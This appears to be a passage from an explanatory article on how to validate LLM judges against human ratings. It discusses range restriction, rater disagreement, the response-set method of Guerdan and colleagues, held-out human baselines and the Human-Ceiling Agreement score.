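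The 75% is not an estimate for all chatbot use. The sample has no follow-up messages and no languages other than English, and its length limit excludes requests in which someone pastes in a document or a long piece of code. People who trade their chat histories for free access may also ask for different things than paying customers do. The human check covered only requests that GPT-4o had labelled open-ended, so it doesn't measure how many open-ended requests GPT-4o wrongly labelled closed. One of the paper's examples of a closed request is to write an email thanking Kathy for her fast reply, which a person could do well in many ways. Requests wrongly labelled open-ended matter less, because even if people would reject 11% of the open-ended labels throughout the dataset, two thirds of the classified requests would still be open-ended.

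### Fifty prompts and 31,250 ratings

For the ratings, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 prompts at random from the 100 and had dozens of models answer each one 50 times. The answers were very repetitive. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers therefore sorted the answers to each prompt into 15 clusters and took one from each. Anyone building a validation set for open-ended requests could do the same. A random sample of the time metaphors would mostly test how a judge rates river metaphors, and would show little about how it rates good but rare ones.

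Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. Raters also compared ten pairs of answers per prompt and judged whether one answer was much better, one was slightly better, or the two were about the same, which added 12,500 ratings. All the raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies.

Each answer has 25 ratings, but the 2,296 raters gave only about 14 each on average, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating comes from a harsh rater or from someone who disliked that particular answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that rater habits affect how many ratings an evaluation needs. When the analysis accounted for how raters behave across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings,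 and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Most validation sets have far fewer raters per item. *ProactBench* (2026), for example, compares its GPT-5.4 judge with a majority vote on items that have at least three ratings.

Adding raters of the same kind makes the average more stable, but a different kind of rater might average differently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers, even though each panel's average was reliable. The Infinity-Chat averages reflect what Prolific users like, and professional writers might rank the same metaphors differently.

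Some of the disagreement in the ratings probably comes from carelessness rather than taste. One prompt asks for a Google ad of two sentences with at most 30 characters each, and the paper prints a pair of answers that both break the limit. Raters who count the characters may well disagree with raters who don't, and the instructions told raters to follow their intuition when unsure.

### What three ratings can hide

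Suppose 25 people rate two jokes about electric vehicles. The ratings in this example are invented, though the request is in the dataset.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Joke B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 3.4 |

If a researcher had asked only three of these people, picked at random, about joke A, there would have been a 20% chance (15/25 × 14/24 × 13/23) that all three loved it and a 5% chance that all three hated it. The ratings would therefore show no disagreement in a quarter of cases. In 35% of cases, at least two of the three would have hated the joke, although most of the 25 love it.

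A 2–1 split among three raters is also hard to interpret. It would occur 75% of the time with joke A's ratings, and 23% of the time even if only two of the 25 people disliked the joke.

The division among raters is visible only in the full set of twenty-five ratings. Both jokes average 3.4, and a judge that gives joke A a 3 comes close to that average while agreeing with none of the raters. To represent the split, a study needs either the full distribution of ratings or raters who may mark several verdicts as reasonable. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless compared the models with the average rating. They reasoned that people often prefer different answers even when the average ratings are similar, and that a good judge should recognise such answers as equally good.

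### How closely the models tracked the average

The researchers tested three kinds of automatic score. For 56 language models they used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word *i*, given the words before it))

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the answer, and the researchers counted lower perplexity as higher quality. They also used the scores of six reward models. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Prometheus 7B, a small open model trained for grading, served as judges and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each judge with two prompts, one about overall quality and one about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Much stronger judges have appeared since.

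Besides the full set, the researchers examined answers of similar quality and contested answers. To select answers of similar quality, they discarded those with unusually high or low average ratings. The strictest filter kept answers between Q1 − 0.5 × (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 0.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the average ratings. This left 598 of the 750 answers. The contested answers are those whose ratings have the highest Shannon entropy, which peaks when ratings are spread evenly over all five marks. The table shows correlations with the average human rating.

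| Source of the scores | All 750 answers | 598 of similar quality | 120 most contested | 30 most contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 language models, average | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Six reward models, average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Best reward model (Tulu 3 8B) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, three criteria | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

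The paper calls this correlation Pearson in its text and Spearman in its captions. Pearson uses the scores themselves, while Spearman uses only their order. The choice probably matters little for GPT-4o's five marks, but it could matter a lot for perplexity. A garbled answer can have an enormous perplexity that dominates a Pearson correlation but only puts the answer last in Spearman's ranking.

The researchers correlated the difference between a model's two scores with the human preference across the pairs of answers. The correlation was only 0.24 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for the language models' perplexities. But GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a five-point scale, so it probably gave both answers the same score in many pairs. It might have done better if it had compared the two answers directly, as judges do on MT-Bench.

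Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality or when people disagree about them. The correlations fell for these answers, but that alone does not show that the models judged them worse.

### A narrower range lowers any correlation

Height predicts weight fairly well among adults, but hardly at all among people whose heights are within a centimetre of each other. Statisticians call this range restriction. Selecting answers of similar quality lowers the correlation for any rater, human or automated, in the same way.

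Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with the average human rating. The square of that, 0.36, is the share of the variance in its scores that goes along with the human ratings, and the other 0.64 is error. Now keep only answers whose average ratings have half the original spread. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the 0.36 shrinks to 0.09, while the error stays at 0.64. The new share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.64), or 0.12, and its square root gives a correlation of 0.35. The judge has not changed. In general, if *r* is the correlation on the full set and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of human ratings in the subset divided by the spread in the full set, then

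expected correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

This assumes a linear relationship and errors of the same size at every quality level. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but Spearman correlations fall in much the same way.

Jiang and colleagues do not report the spreads, but the formula can still be tested roughly by assuming that the average ratings follow a bell curve. In that case, the strictest filter should keep 82% of the answers, close to the actual 80%, and *u* should be about 0.69. The next table compares the correlations the formula then predicts with those the researchers found.

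| Source of the scores | Expected from the narrower range alone | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 56 language models, average | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Six reward models, average | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Best reward model | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, three criteria | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The narrower range could explain the whole drop for the language models and the best reward model, and most of the drop for GPT-4o. The rest of GPT-4o's drop might reflect a real weakness, or the bell curve might be a poor approximation. If the dataset has a long tail of very bad answers, discarding them would narrow the range more than the formula implies.

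The researchers report that their findings held when they selected similar answers in other ways, but the results for the language models depended on the method. Selecting the most similar 40% from all the answers together lowered the models' average correlation from 0.36 to between 0.15 and 0.27, while selecting the most similar 60% within each prompt raised it to between 0.37 and 0.41. Range restriction could explain the difference, since selecting within each prompt preserves the differences between prompts. Within-prompt selection did lower the judges' average, from 0.31 to between 0.22 and 0.26, so the judges may have some difficulty with similar answers.

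The contested answers raise the same problem, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the most contested answers tend to have averages near the middle of the scale. The subsets are also small, and with 30 answers, chance alone can move a correlation by more than 0.3 in either direction.

Correlation is also a poor test of whether a judge gives equally good answers similar marks, which is what Jiang and colleagues wanted to know. A judge that did so would have a correlation close to zero with the small remaining differences in human ratings, as would a judge that marked those answers at random. A better test would compare how much a judge's marks vary among equally good answers with how much they vary across the whole set.

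Range restriction affects other validation studies too. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o judged several models' answers to Japanese school tests. Its scores for the models correlated with human scores at 0.90 in science and about zero in Japanese. The Japanese test had only four questions, and the human scores on it were all near 25%. The paper names this narrow range as a likely cause of the low correlation. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge was usually within one point of the average of 16 experts, but the marks were near the top of the scale and varied too little for a rank correlation to measure agreement well.

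### A human baseline on the same answers

A more direct test is to measure how well people do on the same subset. For each answer, a researcher would set aside one of the 25 ratings at random, average the other 24, and use that average to select the answers of similar quality. The researcher would then correlate both the judge's marks and the set-aside ratings with the average, first on the full set and then on the subset. If the human correlation falls as much as the judge's, the narrower range is enough to explain the judge's drop. If only the judge's correlation falls, the judge is specifically weak at rating answers of similar quality.

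This baseline would also help interpret GPT-4o's correlation of 0.43 on the full set, which looks low. Suppose two Infinity-Chat raters correlate at 0.20. By the formula used for the physics essays, one more person would correlate with the average of 24 at about 0.41, and GPT-4o would be as good as that person. On the 598 similar answers, range restriction would lower the person's correlation to about 0.30. Each rater saw so few answers that the ratings set aside would come from many people, and differences in their strictness would make the baseline somewhat lower than one consistent person's.

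*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares judges with held-out raters in this way on other datasets. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also reports both the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other, for systems that write long research answers. Both kinds of agreement rose when the researchers compared only the most dissimilar systems, as range restriction would predict. When they compared only the best systems, the judge's agreement with people fell and was consistently lower than agreement between people. A narrower range should also lower agreement between people, so the gap suggests that the judge had some real difficulty telling good systems apart.

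## Letting raters give every verdict they find reasonable

The 25 ratings per answer in Infinity-Chat show how raters disagreed with each other, but each rater could give an answer only one mark. Someone who hesitated between 3 and 4 before choosing 4 looks the same in the data as someone who chose 4 without considering 3. To record the difference, a researcher has to ask raters for every mark they would find reasonable.

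The number of acceptable answers to a question does not determine how many verdicts on a reply are reasonable. "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four acceptable answers, but each reply has only one reasonable verdict, such as correct for 13 and incorrect for 15. "What is the capital of Australia?" has one acceptable answer, but a model might reply "Canberra, the country's largest city", which gives the right name and adds a false detail. That reply is correct under EVOUNA's marking rules and incorrect under the guidelines of Thakur and colleagues. A rater with neither set of rules could reasonably give either verdict, and adding more reference answers would not help the rater decide.

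Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this second problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that when raters see more than one reasonable verdict, the usual way of validating a judge can pick the wrong judge. Such cases arise when the rater lacks context, nobody has precisely defined the quality being rated, or people disagree on principle. For example, an insult may be friendly banter, and a long answer may be helpful to one reader and tiresome to another.

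### Forced choice and response sets

Nearly all the studies described so far used forced choice, in which the rater gives a single verdict. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every verdict that seems reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, first version) used judge prompts for the two formats that differ mainly in one line, which reads either "Select the ONE option that best applies" or "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply".

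A response set is the set of verdicts a rater finds reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets (only yes, only no, and both), a question with three options has seven, and a five-point scale has 31. A rating task is under-specified if there are more possible response sets than options on the form, because some raters then cannot express their view. Adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no task fixes this if raters are told to choose it whenever both verdicts seem reasonable. The same fix on a five-point scale would require 26 extra options.

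The "tie" option in pairwise comparison only partly solves the problem. It suits a rater who thinks two travel blogs are equally good, but not one who thinks either could be better, depending on whether the reader wants practical tips or atmosphere. MT-Bench voters also had instructions to use ties sparingly, so some probably picked a winner when they would have accepted either.

### The same views and opposite majorities

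Suppose a chatbot's answer comes up for review and raters must say whether it is helpful. Of the raters, 30% find only "yes" reasonable, 30% find only "no" reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. Under forced choice, the last group has to pick one. If they pick "yes" nine times in ten, the share of "yes" verdicts is

0.30 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.66

Now suppose that an automated judge, asked many times, has exactly the same response sets in the same proportions, but picks "no" nine times in ten when it finds both reasonable. Its share of "yes" verdicts is

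0.30 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.34

| How the verdicts are summarised | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Majority under forced choice | Yes | No |
| Share choosing "yes" under forced choice | 66% | 34% |
| Share finding "yes" reasonable | 70% | 70% |
| Share finding "no" reasonable | 70% | 70% |

A validation study with forced choice and a majority label would count this item as an error by the judge. Collecting more forced-choice ratings would only make the estimates of 66% and 34% more precise.

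The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same forced choices can come from different views. If 66% of raters found only "yes" reasonable and 34% only "no", "yes" would again get 66%, although no rater was in doubt. Guerdan and colleagues give an example in which one judge reproduces people's forced choices exactly and another does not, even though only the second has the same response sets as people. Half of the people find the first option reasonable and 60% the second. By the paper's definitions, the figures for the judge that matches their forced choices are 40% and 100%. (The paper prints 60% for the second figure, which understates the mismatch.)

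### Views, slips and tie-breaking

The full model adds mistakes. A rater may overlook an option that they would endorse on a careful reading, or tick one by accident. Three things therefore lie between what raters think and what a researcher records:

forced choices = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set on careful reflection, which is what the researcher wants to know. E is a table of error rates, the probabilities that a rater with one response set reports another. F is a table of tie-breaking habits, the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option in it.

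In the example, θ is 30%, 30% and 40%. If one rater in ten mistakenly reports one of the other two sets at random, the reported shares become 30.5%, 30.5% and 39%, and "yes" gets 0.305 + 0.39 × 0.9, or 65.6%. These mistakes move the result by less than half a point, while the difference in how people and the judge break ties moved it by 32 points. Mistakes that mostly favour one verdict would have a larger effect than random ones.

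Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no slips, researchers can recover θ from forced choices only if the task is fully specified. With two options, forced choices give only one number, the share of "yes". The shares of the three possible response sets (only "yes", only "no", or both) sum to one, which leaves two unknowns, so many combinations of shares fit the data equally well.

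The model assumes that all raters are equally prone to slips, and that all raters who find both verdicts on an item reasonable have the same chance of picking "yes". Real raters probably differ, since some people habitually give the benefit of the doubt. The model also attributes none of the variation in the judge's verdicts to slips. It covers only tasks with a fixed list of options, which excludes written feedback and continuous scales.

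### What the judge is for

If two agreement measures rank different judges first, choosing between those judges requires another criterion. Guerdan and colleagues compare judges on two practical tasks: content filtering, where the judge selects which outputs to block, and prevalence estimation, where it estimates what share of a model's outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

Both tasks need a cutoff, written τ. An output counts as toxic if at least a share τ of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. The cutoff is a policy choice. A service for children might block anything that a fifth of raters could reasonably call toxic, while a forum for political argument might require a clear majority. Decision consistency is the share of outputs for which the judge's response sets fall on the same side of the cutoff as the raters' response sets.

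Forced choice can make a property look rarer than it does when raters give their full response set, meaning every verdict they find reasonable. Unless raters make mistakes, they pick "toxic" only if they find it reasonable, so the share who pick it can't exceed the share who find it reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters pick "toxic" and another 15% find it reasonable but pick "not toxic". With a cutoff of 50%, the output counts as toxic by response sets, at 55%, but as not toxic by forced choice, at 40%.

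This definition of success favors response sets, because measures based on them are likely to select judges that do well on a target also based on them. The definition suits a filter that should catch whatever many people could reasonably object to, but it works less well for a developer who wants to predict which of two answers a user will click on. That user also makes a forced choice, and how users break ties is part of what the developer wants to predict.

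### Eleven rating tasks

The final version of the paper reports experiments with nine commercial language models on 11 existing rating tasks. In three tasks, human raters judged pairs or sets of sentences, for example whether one statement follows from another, with 100 ratings per item. In four, they rated the relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency of news summaries, with eight ratings per item. In three more, with three ratings per item, they judged whether an article supports a sentence, whether a chatbot's reply uses a given fact, and whether the reply is understandable. In the last, they rated how toxic an online comment is. The researchers used 200 items from each task and gave each model both a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt.

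Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. In an example from the notes that accompany their software, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge by their criterion but came fourth by forced-choice agreement.

The judges broke ties differently from one another, and the same judge broke them differently on different tasks. The researchers infer that judges must also differ from people, since people cannot match all the judges at once. This inference is sound, but it does not show how much any particular judge differs from people.

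Nobody measured the human side, because the existing datasets contain only forced choices. The researchers instead reconstructed people's response sets with an assumed rate β, the probability that someone who picked the negative verdict would also have found the positive one reasonable:

share finding "toxic" reasonable = share picking "toxic" + β × share not picking it

With β at 0.3, a comment that 40% of people called toxic gets 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58%, which is above a 50% cutoff. Any comment that at least 29% of people called toxic would also be above it.

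The reconstruction is crude. It applies the same β to every item in a task, so even a comment that nobody called toxic is treated as one that 30% of people could reasonably call toxic. It also assumes that people who picked "toxic" had no doubts. The experiments therefore show how much the choice of judge could depend on unrecorded doubts of this kind, but not how many such doubts people had.

### A judge that called nearly everything toxic

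The first version of the paper tested five judges on the toxicity task alone and reported a loss of up to 34%. Its detailed results show how the reconstruction can produce such a figure. The table gives the decision consistency of two of these judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, at a cutoff of 50%. The usual agreement measure selected Claude in every column.

| Assumed β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
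|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

The 34% apparently comes from the column for 0.3, where Claude's 55% is about a third lower than Mistral's 84%. But a higher β can only move comments from "not toxic" to "toxic". Mistral's own verdicts should have stayed the same across the columns. If they did, the rise in its score from 6% to 100% means that at least 94% of the comments moved to "toxic" and that Mistral had classed all of those as toxic. A program that called every comment toxic would have had about the same scores.

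Decision consistency is percent agreement applied to the cutoff, so it can hide a one-sided judge, just as percent agreement hid judge A's weakness in the first section. Sensitivity and specificity would have exposed this. The 34% is therefore poor evidence that the usual method had overlooked a better judge. It does show that the ranking depends heavily on an unmeasured quantity, since Claude was far better with β at zero.

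This weakness may not affect the final version's other ten tasks, which use different material. All the judges in the first version are now obsolete, so researchers would have to measure again how current models break ties.

### Simulated raters

The researchers also ran simulations, in which they knew the true response sets. They generated people's views on 100 items, along with 50 judges that deviated from those views by varying amounts. They then used each agreement measure to select a judge and checked how well that judge performed on filtering and prevalence estimation.

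All the measures worked about equally well when the task was fully specified, or when people and judges broke ties in the same direction. When they broke ties in opposite directions, the usual measures (percent agreement, kappa and alpha) often selected poor judges, but the mean squared error between the judge's and people's response-set shares still worked well. In the example above, that error is zero because "yes" and "no" each appear in 70% of people's verdicts and 70% of the judge's.

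Fully specifying the task also saved labour, because a judge selected with one rating per item was then as good as one selected with three ratings per item on an under-specified task. However, one rating per item was a weak basis for decisions about the outputs themselves. On 30% of items, those decisions differed from the ones based on everyone's views.

The size of these effects depends on how often raters are in doubt, and the simulations assume a great deal of doubt. Every possible response set is equally common on average, so in a yes-or-no task an average of one third of raters find both verdicts reasonable. That may be realistic for judgments of humour or helpfulness, but the effects would be very small for trivia questions, where raters nearly always agree.

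Mistakes by raters mattered less than tie-breaking, even when 30% of ratings were wrong. Guerdan and colleagues explain that these mistakes move the target for every judge at once, so they change the order of the judges only if they move it towards one judge and away from another. That was unlikely in the simulation because the judges deviated from people at random. A real judge may share people's mistakes, such as favouring fluent prose, which would give it an advantage over a judge that did not. The software notes therefore seem too optimistic in advising that even hastily collected response sets are good enough for choosing a judge, although they add that careful rating remains important for measuring a judge's absolute quality.

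### Recommendations and costs

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible and otherwise collecting response sets from both people and judges. They compare the people's responses with the judges' using mean squared error. They also recommend collecting more than three ratings per item, because fewer are not enough to show how people's views are distributed.

Many developers already have forced-choice ratings and do not want to start again. For them, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people for both kinds of rating on about 100 items. In the helpfulness example, 36 of the 66 people in every hundred who picked "yes" also found "no" reasonable, which is 55%. Of the 34 who picked "no", four also found "yes" reasonable, or 12%. A developer who knew these two rates could reconstruct the response sets from forced choices alone:

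"yes" reasonable: 0.66 + 0.12 × 0.34 = 0.70

"no" reasonable: 0.34 + 0.55 × 0.66 = 0.70

With only 100 pairs, the second result would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The method also assumes that the rates are the same for every item, but raters are surely torn more often over a borderline comment than over a plain insult.

A developer who cannot collect new ratings can check whether the preferred judge changes as β varies, as it did on the toxicity task. The last resort is to compare whole distributions of forced choices instead of majority labels. The researchers recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and gives the same result in either order. Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order, and on the toxicity task it selected Claude in one order and Mistral in the other.

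Response sets need no more computing, since the judge still gives one short reply per item. Their effect on human raters' time is less certain, because the researchers did not measure it. Ticking both boxes may be quicker than struggling to choose between "yes" and "no", but considering each of five or ten options separately probably takes longer.

Measuring agreement between people also becomes more complicated. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes two approaches. One treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question, and the other treats the whole set as one value and defines a distance between sets. If one rater ticks "yes" and another ticks both "yes" and "no", they agree on one option and differ on the other, so a simple distance between their sets is one half. *Multi-Label Agreement* points out that the two approaches can coincide, because this distance is the sum of the differences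 on the separate options, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Raters could also tick every verdict to save effort, and a judge that did the same would then match them perfectly. Including a few items with obvious verdicts, such as the dummy answers in the trivia experiment, would expose both the raters and the judge.

### Could better instructions remove the disagreement?

Many researchers would object that apparent differences of interpretation often come from carelessness or a badly written guideline, and that the solution is a better guideline. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes the two positions as prescriptive annotation, which assumes one correct label for each item, and descriptive annotation, which allows several valid interpretations.

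The objection is strong on matters of marking policy, which the developer is entitled to decide. For example, a sentence in the guidelines can settle how precise a date has to be. In the MemUse study, new annotators who had gone through worked examples agreed much better on the open question than the first pair had. Asking the first pair for response sets would have recorded confusion that the researchers could largely remove.

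Instructions do not always work so well. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted images by how much cloud obscured the view. The written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden", but of the votes on images that the reference annotator had classed as cloudy, 59% were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". Three months later the reference annotator relabelled 232 images and changed 54% of the exact labels, though 94% of the images given a visibility class both times stayed within one class of the original. These changes could be errors, but forced choice would also produce them if the annotator found two neighbouring classes reasonable and picked one each time.

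Both kinds of disagreement usually occur together. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 100 items on which people labeled how two pieces of text were connected, such as by cause or by order in time. It attributed 31% of the disagreement to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence implies another persists with more ratings, and that noise alone cannot explain it.

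Asking annotators to review their own labels can help separate error from interpretation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled when judged against a shared label, but that the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on others when judged against each annotator's own later assessment. People stood by their labels even where they disagreed with the consensus. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, but that does not obviously explain why annotators reported fewer mistakes on them.

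Guerdan and colleagues accept that more context and sharper definitions reduce indeterminacy, and they propose response sets for the indeterminacy that remains. That order seems right, but a guideline can always produce agreement on what counts as a funny joke, for example by requiring a pun. Validating a judge against the resulting labels would then test how well it detects puns. Response sets have a different limitation, because they record what raters find reasonable, and raters can be wrong. If most raters overlook a false claim in a medical answer, most of their response sets will include "correct", and a judge that catches the error will score lower for it.

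## Comparing a judge with one more human

Response sets usually require new ratings. Researchers who only have ordinary ratings from several people can still work out what score a person would get in the judge's place. They can then tell whether the judge's agreement score is high or low for the task.

### Why pooling favours the judge

Many studies measure how well the judge agrees with a pooled human label, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with each other. As the first section explained, this favours the judge, because pooling removes noise only from the labels used to assess the judge.

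Suppose any two raters' marks correlate at 0.50 and the pooled label is the average of five raters. By the formula used for the physics essays, a sixth rater would correlate with that average at about 0.65. A judge as good as one person would also reach about 0.65, so it would look 0.15 better than people if compared with the 0.50 correlation between two raters. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, which in this example is 0.91.

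Morabito and colleagues made this uneven comparison. When scored against the average, even one more rater of the same quality would be expected to exceed the level of human agreement they called "the practical ceiling" for a judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring how well both the judge and the humans agree with individual annotators. Its judge checked chatbot replies for violations of a rubric and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with single annotators, while pairs of annotators had 0.76. The human figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 0.14 in either direction.

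### Holding out one rater at a time

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, published in November 2026, He, Shan and colleagues reanalysed three studies in which language models had judged programmers' work. The first has 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three ratings each for content, conciseness and fluency. In the second, six people scored 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change to a program) from 0 to 4 on how well each described the change ("What") and the reason for it ("Why"). In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

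The researchers used the best judge from each original study, all now old: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The pooled label was the median rating. To get a comparable human score, they held out each rater in turn and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure that rater's agreement with the median of the others.

The judges scored below a held-out human rater in all nine comparisons, which cover three qualities of the summaries in each language, two of the commit messages, and readability. On "Why", GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the median rating, and the held-out rater had 0.78. On readability, Mistral Large scored 0.28 and the held-out rater 0.40, a gap within the margin of error. Both judges seemed better than people when compared with the raters' alpha with one another, which was 0.69 on "Why" and 0.23 on readability.

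### Contested items

Judges look best relative to people on the items that people dispute most. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Beyond correlation*, using pairs of sentences that five people had labelled. On the most disputed pairs, people had an alpha of 0.04 with one another, while Claude 3 Sonnet had an alpha of 0.37 with their majority label. On pairs where all five people agreed, Claude's alpha with them was only 0.83. They proposed reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. They also showed in a simulation that a program giving random labels can seem to match people if enough of the items are disputed.

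Selecting items by disagreement can produce this effect on its own. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are equally good at marking answers right or wrong, and a researcher keeps only the answers on which Anna and Ben disagree. Anna and Ben now agree 0% of the time. Clara has to side with one of them on every answer, so her agreement with the two of them averages 50%. She looks much better than they do, although marking by coin toss would also average 50%. Range restriction lowers agreement for people and judges alike, but this kind of selection penalises only the people whose disagreement decided which items to keep.

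He and colleagues tested for both problems. They called a commit message contested if the six raters' marks differed by two points or more. Half the messages were contested on "Why". The table shows how GPT-4's lead on these messages shrank with each correction. The leads were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Human comparison on contested "Why" messages | Human score | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's lead |
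|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Held-out rater with the median of the others | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Held-out rater, with separate raters selecting the messages | – | – | 0.03 |

Most of the 0.24 came from pooling, and the remaining 0.06 could be chance. For the last row, three of the six raters determined which messages were contested. The other three supplied both the human score and GPT-4's target. The result is an average over all 20 ways of dividing the raters.

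GPT-4 still did better in one comparison. On the contested messages, its average alpha with individual raters was 0.46, compared with 0.40 among the raters themselves, a small but statistically significant difference. This comparison does not pool the ratings, but it is still affected by selection, because the messages were classed as contested when these raters disagreed about them.

On contested summaries, the held-out baseline did not remove the judge's lead. GPT-4-turbo was 0.43 ahead in both languages when judging content. Three ratings per summary are too few to divide into two panels, so the researchers used one human rating in place of the judge's and called a summary contested if the other two differed. The human rating led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries. On the same summaries and against the same two ratings, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

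He and colleagues conclude that the lead is not evidence that GPT-4-turbo judges better. Based on their figures, it even appears to have done worse on contested summaries than a person in the same position.

Selecting unanimous items has the opposite effect. If a researcher keeps only the items on which every rater agreed, the human score is 1.00 by construction, so any imperfect judge scores lower. GPT-4 scored 0.58 on unanimous "Why" messages, an apparent gap of 0.42. When the messages were selected without using the held-out rater's ratings, people scored 0.76, and GPT-4 was still significantly lower. With the same check, Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest readability items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The way items were grouped therefore explains part, but not all, of the judges' apparent weakness on clear items.

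### Newer models and panels of agents

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two multi-agent methods. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to save money. The table gives alpha over all items, and the last four columns show the judges' agreement with the median rating.

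| Work judged | Held-out human | Original judge | Three newer models | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.49–0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Commit messages, "What" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages, "Why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.19 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

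The newer models improved on the original judge for "What" but did worse on "Why" and readability. This does not show that they are worse judges. The newer models had to use prompts that the original studies had picked because those prompts suited older models. The original judges had also scored best among several candidates on these same items, so some of their advantage was probably luck. Alpha also drops if a judge is uniformly stricter than people, even if it ranks the work in the same order.

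On readability, neither multi-agent method's score differed significantly from the held-out rater's. Combining several opinions may have helped by removing noise from the judge's marks, which would again put a single person at a disadvantage. But the use of several agents may not explain the result, because GPT-5.4-mini working alone did nearly as well on readability by the measure described next, and the margins of error overlapped. SE-Jury also scored −0.04 on "Why", so its success on readability is little guide to how it will do on another task.

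### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for clear and contested items make it hard to rank many judges, so He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let *C* be the average distance between two raters' marks and *D* the average distance between the judge's mark and the raters' marks. Let *R* be the average distance from the raters' marks for a program that draws marks at random, in proportion to how often raters used them. The item's weight *w* is R − C, or zero if that is negative. Then

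HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A judge scores 0 if it is no closer to the raters than the random program is, and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. The paper's example has three items marked on a five-point scale, with all five marks equally common overall.

| Raters' marks | C | R | Weight | Judge's mark | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
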